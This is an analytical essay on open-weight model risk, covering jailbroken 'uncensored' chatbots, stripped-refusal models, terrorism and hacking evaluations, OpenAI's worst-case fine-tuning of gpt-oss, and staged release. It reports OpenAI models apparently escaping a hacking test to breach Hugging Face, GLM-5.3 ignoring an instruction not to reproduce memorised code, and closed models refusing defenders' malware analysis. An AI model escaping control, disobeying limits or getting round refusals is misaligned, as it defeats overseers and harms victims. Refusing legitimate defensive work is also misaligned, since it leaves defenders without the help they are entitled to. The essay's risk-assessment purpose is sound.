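In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold on a hacking forum. The seller had built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, and claimed to have trained it on data about malicious software. SlashNext asked it to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice, and the email it produced was persuasive. GPT-J has about 6 billion weights and was well behind the best models of 2023, so this kind of fraud evidently doesn't require a leading model.

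Other sellers later took over the name. In 2025 another security firm, Cato Networks, examined two chatbots sold as WormGPT. One used Mixtral, the open-weight model from Mistral. The other passed customers' messages to Grok, along with hidden instructions to ignore its usual rules. A criminal who pays for an "uncensored" chatbot may therefore be getting a hosted model with a special prompt, and the company running the model can cut off access once it notices.

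Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects open-weight models to change fraud more deeply. Saxe argues that criminals could fine-tune a leading open-weight model to run long confidence tricks, in which a fraudster spends weeks befriending someone before asking for money. The model would write in convincing everyday language and need little supervision. This is plausible, because the expensive part of such a fraud is the time people spend chatting with victims. But it is a forecast, and the fraud that stripped models have already caused is hard to count because a message carries no reliable sign of which model wrote it.

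### Plots and attacks involving AI

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, keeps a record of plots and attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. In July 2026 it listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. These figures cover AI tools of every kind, not just altered models, and they don't show how many of the deaths would have been avoided if the attackers had not used AI.

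Some well-known cases of misuse involved ordinary hosted models. Police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on January 1, 2025, had used ChatGPT to research explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, after telling it the work was legitimate security testing.

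Records like these probably overstate the share of cases that involve hosted services. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own logs, and police can ask for a suspect's conversations. Someone who runs a stripped model at home may leave no trace outside that computer, so investigators learn of it only if they seize and search the machine.

### A test of 27 models on terrorism

In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism ran a pilot test of how 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, respond to people who want help with an attack. The organisation had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism. It tested 26 of them and graded nearly 2,500 responses.

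Testers framed each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no particular purpose, and with a harmless purpose such as research. Each test was one written question and one answer. The testers did not argue with a refusal or try again, as a real user might.

About a third of the responses gave real help with building weapons or preparing attacks meant to kill many people, beyond what a normal web search would have provided. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, the model first refused or warned of the danger, then supplied the content.

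The models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was harm and 42% when it was research, with the technical content unchanged. Compliance also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about keeping an operation secret, planning with AI agents or running autonomous operations. Developers may have focused their refusal training on the questions they expected.

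Two of the 27 were open-weight models that other people had stripped of refusals and posted on mainstream download sites. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The other 25 refused about 61% outright, assuming every model received the same number of requests. Removing refusals therefore made a large difference, but the models that still had them were far from safe.

Closed models were not consistently safer than open-weight ones in the pilot. The two safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Falcon3's result applies only to the version its developer released, because anyone with the weights could remove its safeguards, as with any other open-weight model.

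Two models with their refusals removed are a small sample, and their compliance rates don't measure the quality of their answers. A model that answers every question may answer many of them badly, particularly if removing its refusals also damaged its abilities. Tech Against Terrorism treats all its figures as lower bounds because a persistent user would get more out of the models. That is reasonable for the models' willingness to answer, but less clearly so for the usefulness of their answers, because a grader can rate a detailed answer highly even if it wouldn't work in practice.

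### Would a search engine do as well?

People who doubt the danger often object that the information is already on the internet. They are questioning the model's uplift, which is the help it gives beyond what a person could get without it. If an attacker could have done just as well with a search engine, the model has given no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

For each request, Tech Against Terrorism ran equivalent web searches with an automated agent and gathered what a competent person could find in public sources in a similar time. It then graded how much the model's answer added to that. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, the organisation says graders also need to consider accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

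On that group of weapons, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond the public information. Nine produced material that the organisation judged technically accurate and usable in practice. Only two models in the pilot had had their refusals removed, so at least 13 of the 15 and seven of the nine still had theirs. This is evidence that models, including those with their refusals intact, can add to what a search provides.

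The result is weaker than it first appears because a model was counted if just one of its answers beat the search results. A model that answered 30 such questions, with a 3% chance of beating the search results on each, would have a 60% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.97^30). The number of models counted is therefore compatible with uplift being common or quite rare.

The comparison also depends on who is searching. An automated agent may search more persistently than an angry teenager, so the test may understate what a model would add for the teenager. A trained chemist would find and understand more than the agent, so the model would add less than the test suggests. The test also compares only two sets of information, so it doesn't show whether someone with the better set could build a working weapon.

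Tech Against Terrorism also argues that much of a model's help may build up over a long conversation, as it corrects misunderstandings and settles doubts, whereas the objection is based on the idea of a single decisive fact. The argument is sensible, but the pilot can't support it because each test ended after one answer.

Terrorism researchers disagree about how many attackers would use such help. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin have argued that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because it thinks a stripped model on a private computer fits that preference well. The fit may be weaker than the organisation suggests, since the strongest models need expensive hardware and a phone app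 is simpler than anything a user has to install. Someone selling access to a stripped model as a service would remove both obstacles.

### Open-weight models are months behind in hacking

Hacking is easier to measure than terrorism because testers can build a network, let a model attack it and see how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models this way since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches the best open-weight models with closed models that had similar results and compares their release dates.

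One set of security tests has 70 short tasks. The easiest are meant for a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest for someone with ten years of it. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

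AISI also used simulated company networks. The one it describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates these steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Combining the two kinds of test gives a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

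That range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro. On "The Last Ones", the DeepSeek model did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has fewer of them. It also can't always tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

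The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately assessed GLM-5.2 and found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the results on the short tasks.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used other providers for the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt, but extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of success.

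AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers have something similar without safeguards. For attackers, the gap may be smaller than it was in the tests, because developers of leading closed models filter requests and ban accounts, which normally keeps criminals from using the models' full hacking ability. AISI met almost no such resistance from the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when the testers asked again.

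### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, the Chinese model that US officials suspect of having learned from Anthropic's models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 28.5 for the best US models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself, if somebody directs it to and has already given it a way in. A real network would be harder to attack, because the test network, "The Last Ones", has no defenders watching for intruders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that the designers put there on purpose.

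The institutes also used ExploitBench, a test with 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Scores depend on how far the model gets, from crashing the browser to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the top level, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

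An attacker can seldom do much with a partial exploit, so the zero was more reassuring than the 32%. But that reassurance did not last, because the institutes had tested Kimi K3 through a hosted service before Moonshot published the weights, and Z.AI announced a much stronger model three weeks after their report. Moonshot had also released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by late October, when *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) discussed its mixed reception.

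### GLM-5.3

Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company announced the model on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. By Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

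On September 29, Anthropic published its own study comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected defenders in April because the model could build complete exploits by itself. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

A difference of six is too small to show that Mythos Preview was better. If the attempts were independent, two models of equal ability would typically differ by about ten through chance alone. Attempts on the same flaw are probably not independent, which makes the comparison even less certain. The average of 12% is also a poor guide to the success rate on any particular flaw, because a model could reach it by succeeding almost every time on a few flaws and never on the rest.

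A smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.AI's prices, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026). That price covers the computing but not the work of choosing a target and getting the exploit to it.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that simple techniques got past the refusals in Z.AI's released version of GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Copies of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed were already circulating, but they offer less of an advantage for hacking than they might seem to, because the original's refusals are so easy to bypass.

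Anthropic has a commercial stake in this result too, because it competes with Z.AI, but some supporters of open models also have commercial interests. Newsroom America (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, who wants the United States to publish more open models.

Other testers, who did not share Anthropic's stake, reached compatible results. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking twelve days before Anthropic's study appeared. On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). These assessments support the claim that GLM-5.3 was a large improvement, but the claim that it nearly equals Mythos Preview depends more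 on Anthropic, which decided who could use Mythos Preview.

The comparison also depends on which version of Mythos Preview the testers used. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that some early results came from a weaker version than the one Anthropic had in April.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level of exploit-building in just under five months. AISI had warned that its four-to-seven-month gap could not be used to predict when this would happen, because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of earlier models. Closed models had improved since April, so GLM-5.3 had caught up with an older model, not with the best closed models of the autumn.

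### Irregular's test and the problem of remembered code

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, recover from failures and coordinate steps that depended on one another. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of the attacks and completed three at least once.

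In the three successes, GLM-5.3 started from one compromised application, found ways into other parts of the network, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting the target data. The first closed model Irregular had seen succeed in this way was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Three out of 13 was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

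Completing a scenario "at least once" is a fair standard for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the threat from one who will be caught after the first clumsy attempt. GLM-5.3 never completed ten of the scenarios, which suggests that most multi-stage attacks were still beyond it without human help.

Irregular then tested whether the model could find flaws that researchers had deliberately planted in open-source programs. Irregular reviewed a set of successful runs and found that code GLM-5.3 had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of them. A model that has memorised the original program can spot what has changed, but this would not help it find a flaw that had always been there.

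Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it doesn't make GLM-5.3 unusually weak. But it means tests on well-known code can exaggerate how well any model would find new flaws. High scores on CyberGym may be similarly exaggerated, since that test also uses public flaws. ExploitBench relies less on discovery because it involves building exploits for flaws that have already been described.

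In a further test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did. This may not matter to an attacker, but it should concern a company that uses the model for defence, because a model that violates one restriction may also violate an instruction to leave a customer's live systems alone.

### No attack traced to GLM-5.3

On October 6, more than a month after Z.AI published the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to the warnings in a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level but wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by then.

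Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview itself in April. In Lambert's view, attacks were already increasing and would have increased faster, but without a sudden jump. Lambert described the opposing view as a falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cripple computer systems on an unprecedented scale.

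The lack of reports is good evidence against that extreme prediction. If attackers had shut down hospitals and banks in many countries in September, people would have noticed, whichever model the attackers had used.

It is much weaker evidence that criminals had not used GLM-5.3 at all. No company sees the requests an attacker sends to a private copy, and the victim finds only the damage and perhaps some code. Companies often discover a break-in months later, and many never describe it publicly.

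Suppose criminals had carried out ten serious attacks with GLM-5.3 by October 6, and investigators had a 5% chance of publicly tracing each one. The chance that they would have traced none is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 50 attacks, it falls to about 8%. The 5% is only an illustration, but if tracing is about that rare, five or six weeks without a publicly traced attack could rule out a large number of attacks but not a few.

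Later in October, researchers disclosed a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including one known as PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and share code. People began calling the month "Black October". At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

These events do not show that GLM-5.3 has caused serious harm. Disclosures of flaws do not identify the model used to find them, and the finder is often a defender who wants the flaw repaired. According to Epoch AI, disclosures of serious flaws were already far above their 2025 level in April and May, before GLM-5.3 existed. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had alone found more than 10,000 such flaws. Thieves have also robbed cryptocurrency companies for years without AI.

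Disclosing many flaws at once can still help attackers who have a capable model. Once a company publishes a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then build an exploit to use against customers who have not yet updated. AI could shorten this work from weeks to hours, and it is close to the task on which GLM-5.3 did best.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but by October 30 had become "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. Lambert gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability, but still objected to early descriptions of Mythos Preview as a potential disaster.

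Lambert also argues that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in the Firefox browser. A criminal would still have to put such a page online and get people to visit it before Firefox's makers fixed the flaw.

This is a real obstacle for an amateur with a new model and no plan, but a small one for organised criminals, who have been sending people to harmful web pages for decades. They have usually had to buy their exploits or rely on old ones, so a model that builds new exploits cheaply gives them something that used to be scarce.

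## How can a developer decide whether to release?

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights without knowing what people will do with them. It can estimate the worst case by modifying the model as users might, compare the result with what attackers can already get, and give defenders early access. Legal duties aside, it then has to weigh a small chance of severe harm against benefits to many people.

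### The argument for withholding a model

The argument for keeping the weights private has four steps:

1. Without its safeguards, the model could help people do serious harm.
2. If the developer publishes the weights, somebody will remove the safeguards.
3. The developer cannot take the weights back.
4. Publishing would add more harm than benefit.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make a detailed case of this kind. They accept that open release had done more good than harm up to then, but expect some future models to be too risky to publish, at least at first.

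A model can sound dangerous without giving anyone a new ability. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack. But both studies tested older models, and by July 2025 OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as capable of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Findings about one model may not apply to the next, so each developer has to test its own.

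Somebody will almost certainly remove a popular model's refusals, since people have already done this to thousands of models. But removing refusals only exposes what the model learned in training. If the developer kept specialised biology out of the training data, an attacker still has to supply it. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because users get past the safeguards of hosted models too. A host can at least see such attempts and fix the weakness.

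Nobody seriously disputes that publishing a model is irreversible. The usual objection to withholding one is that if a rival will publish something similar in a few months, the developer controls only the timing. This objection has some force, since the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. But a few months can be valuable if defenders use them. The expectation that others will publish can also be self-fulfilling, because if every developer holds it, none of them holds back.

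Step 4 is the hardest to establish. Kapoor and colleagues say that open weights let more people decide what models may say, increase innovation, speed up science, allow more outside scrutiny and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. But they note that some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and that open models do little to reduce the dominance of the few companies that make AI chips. Seger and colleagues argue that developers can provide many of the same benefits with less risk, for instance by giving vetted researchers deeper access through a service. They also worry that companies would choose friendly auditors, and such access depends on the developer's goodwill.

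### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
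5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They conclude that those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger, but not that the studies were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two cases and reached opposite conclusions. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they found considerable marginal risk. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced over 100,000 of them with older techniques. But open-weight models let someone with no skill make convincing images of a particular person, often on an ordinary laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues saw no feasible way to stop the general image models from spreading,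 but they thought a crackdown on versions tuned for abuse was feasible and justified.

In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight ones. This judgement relied on two stated assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both are much less certain now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, which builds working exploits. In August 2026, Axios also reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A developer that relied on the 2024 answer today would be misusing the method, because its last step is to revisit the assumptions.

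The result also depends on what the model is compared with. A model may add a lot to what a search engine provides, a little to what a closed service provides, and nothing to what the best open-weight model already provides. Developers tend to compare with the best open-weight model, which is reasonable for a single release but can fail badly over a series of releases.

If a developer compares a new model only with the best existing open-weight model, a series of small increases in ability can add up to a large one. ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on Chrome's engine, provides an example. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 gives scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3, three models published within about ten weeks. A rule allowing any release that scored no more than 10 points above the best existing open-weight model would have allowed Kimi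 K3, which scored 7.8 points above GLM-5.2, and blocked GLM-5.3, which scored 22.2 points above Kimi K3. But the rule would also have allowed four successive releases that each added 7.5 points, giving attackers the same 30-point increase. A developer can avoid this only by also setting an absolute limit on ability, above which it will not publish a model whatever others have done.

An absolute limit also has a drawback. Once a rival has published a model above the limit, a developer that still withholds its own protects nobody and leaves honest users with the rival's model, which may have weaker safeguards.

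### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Publishing a program's source code usually helps defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find flaws, the fixes tend to be simple, and automatic updates deliver them. Seger and colleagues use five factors from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to ask whether the same is true of AI models. The factors are whether each side could have got the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily fixes spread.

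They tentatively conclude that open release of advanced models favours attackers more than open-source software does. Nobody understands a model well enough to fix it the way a programmer fixes a faulty line of code. Users also have less reason to install updates. An ordinary security update protects the person who installs it, whereas an update that makes a model refuse more requests mainly protects other people and limits what the user can do.

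This reasoning concerns flaws in the model itself. When a model finds flaws in other software, defenders can repair that software, so the balance between attackers and defenders depends mostly on how fast companies install updates. In biology the repair might be a vaccine, which takes far longer to develop and distribute. There is no repair for someone whose face appears in an abusive image. A developer therefore has to judge this balance separately for each kind of misuse.

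An incident in July 2026 gave an unusually clear example of how a released model can help defenders. Over a weekend, intruders used an AI agent system to break into the model-sharing site Hugging Face and steal credentials from its internal systems. The agent system carried out the whole attack, in tens of thousands of automated actions. When Hugging Face asked leading closed models to help analyse the malicious code, their safeguards blocked the work, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. The company finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. It advised other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need one, both to avoid refusals and to keep stolen credentials on their own systems.

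Help Net Security reported that the attacker was a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had not published any of their weights, so keeping the models closed did not prevent this attack. Days after OpenAI's admission, Nvidia and other technology companies formed an alliance to promote open models for defence.

The breach is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that will not refuse them and that they can run privately. It is weaker evidence for publishing the strongest models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the best closed models. Hugging Face needed a model that could read malicious code, not one that could write new exploits. Vetted access would also have dealt with the refusals if Hugging Face had registered beforehand, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to another company.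 Hugging Face has a business interest in open models, although that doesn't change what happened during its investigation.

### Who ends up with power

People who defend open release often worry less about any single kind of misuse than about a few companies controlling the most powerful technology. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) examined the hope that openness would prevent this, before the debate over releasing language model weights began. The paper is mainly about publishing source code and scientific ideas, but much of its reasoning also applies to weights.

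In the short term, Bostrom expected openness to do good, because more people could use the technology at little cost. In the longer term, he worried about the race to build AI more capable than people. If everyone has the same methods, the leading developers will be close together. Suppose making an advanced system safe takes six months after it works. A developer with a year's lead can wait and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind. In a close race, developers also lose ground by adding any safeguard that makes a system slower or less capable.

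Openness makes it less likely that one small group takes all the benefits of advanced AI, which Bostrom acknowledged could be an important consideration. But it doesn't spread power evenly, because when everyone has the same methods, the advantage goes to whoever owns the most computing power, usually people who are already rich or already govern. Anyone can download a very large model, but running millions of copies still takes a data centre. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among chip makers.

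Bostrom also rejected the idea that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. If they all descend from the same published model, they may share the same fault.

The racing argument is weaker for published weights than for published science, because a rival who downloads a finished model gets its abilities without learning how to build the next one. The leader may therefore keep more of its lead. The rival can still fine-tune the model, study it and use it to do research, so some of the effect remains. Bostrom's most practical suggestion was to be open about safety methods and goals even where openness about abilities is unwise, and a developer can do that without publishing any weights.

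### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of how an altered version would behave. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead made gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could and measured the result.

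The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, suitable training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own best training methods. OpenAI's safety rules track three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The researchers tested biology and hacking but left out self-improvement, because the model was far below a dangerous level and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

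OpenAI first cut the model's refusal rate to close to zero, which left its general ability intact. It then trained one version further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. It published only an outline of the training and did not release the altered weights.

The relevant level in OpenAI's rules was "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers mainly compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. In biology they also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

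| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems in real experiments | Worse | Better than all three |
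| Outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity group | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional hacking contests | Worse | Not tested |
| Simulated computer networks | Both solved none without hints | Not tested |

The extra training helped a lot in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. It scored higher than experts on long answers about biological threats, but still did worse than them at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The training hardly helped with hacking. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures were general, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of the professional contest problems. That many attempts would be feasible for an attacker searching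 public code at home, but not for one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network.

OpenAI halved several biology data sets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, so OpenAI published the weights.

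### What critics made of the test

OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method, among them METR (2025), which evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as adopted. OpenAI corrected a faulty biology test and added training aimed at the altered model's weakest skill. It did not publish what score would have counted as High, and told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but would not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close the altered model came or what result would have stopped the release.

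METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The definition of the attacker did not cover some plausible cases, such as a biology company that heavily retrains the model for honest reasons and publishes the result for others to build on. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's statement before publication. METR says it removed one reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request and changed none of its conclusions.

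In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured the model against a moving target, by its own internal rules and without external oversight. The complaint about a moving target is fair, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could push open-weight models to a dangerous level without a clear jump in any one release. The complaint about oversight is fair if it means that no outsider could block the release, but METR and SecureBio did examine parts of the work.

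The measurements could overstate or understate the danger. The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous by comparison than it was. But the training data was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers did not give the model the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The "worst case" is also only the worst that a skilled team managed in the summer of 2025, and an attacker in 2026 can use better software to run the model and much better AI to help alter it.

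Even so, this was much better evidence than a refusal rate, and the decision to release gpt-oss looks defensible. More capable open-weight models have since come out, so gpt-oss adds little to the danger now, whatever it added in 2025.

Other developers have been slower to publish anything similar. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released comparable open-weight models within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety rules, and adds that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In its model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai says that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected and gives detailed scores, but reports no test of a version altered to be as dangerous as possible. Anthropic published results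 from a copy stripped of its safeguards a month after the weights came out, too late to affect Z.ai's decision to release it.

### Three ways to release in stages

A developer that is unsure whether to release a model can release it in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. It announced the model in February but published only a small version, saying that people might use the full version to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

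OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months to give researchers time to study misuse and other developers time to think about their own releases. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two graduate students had already built and published a model of similar size. The delay gave outsiders time to study how convincing GPT-2's text was and how to detect it. It probably prevented little harm, because GPT-2 was too weak to do much. OpenAI also couldn't reverse any stage, because it published the model's weights each time.

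Seger and colleagues recommend a staged release in which every stage runs on the developer's own service, so the developer can watch how people use the model and can withdraw it. They also warn that if the developer has to keep adding protections between stages, the model is probably unsafe to publish, because people with the weights could remove those protections.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 to test and strengthen its safeguards. When the company announced the model on August 14, 2026, it said it would spend two weeks on this work while selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. A researcher at Concordia AI, which had worked with Z.ai on its risk framework, said that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in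 Cyber Defence* (2026). The German site KIberblick (2026) reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights, and Fasano and colleagues later got past it most of the time. The two weeks of strengthening therefore did little for the downloaded copies, which mattered most. The model's page on Hugging Face has shown 410,074 downloads in a single month.

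The delay may have done more for defenders. Z.ai said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in widely used software, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It presented the model as an "open shield", while acknowledging that it could not control what people did with the weights. But around the launch, 53 of 2,436 flaws were public and the rest were still under embargo, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Some of the embargoed flaws may already have had fixes, but if finders normally keep a flaw secret until its fix is ready, the two-week delay was far too short to fix most of them.

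Anthropic had used vetted access to give defenders much more time. It restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The defenders had nearly five months before GLM-5.3's weights were public, and found more than 10,000 flaws. This is by far the best result of the three, although flaws still have to be repaired once they are found. Access was also limited to defenders on Anthropic's list, which leaves out many small companies and volunteers whose software many people depend on.

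*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that plans to publish its model eventually can combine the two approaches by first giving vetted defenders access, then publishing once they have fixed the most serious flaws. The release date would then depend on how quickly the defenders work, and competitors may win customers in the meantime.

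### A decision for an imagined model

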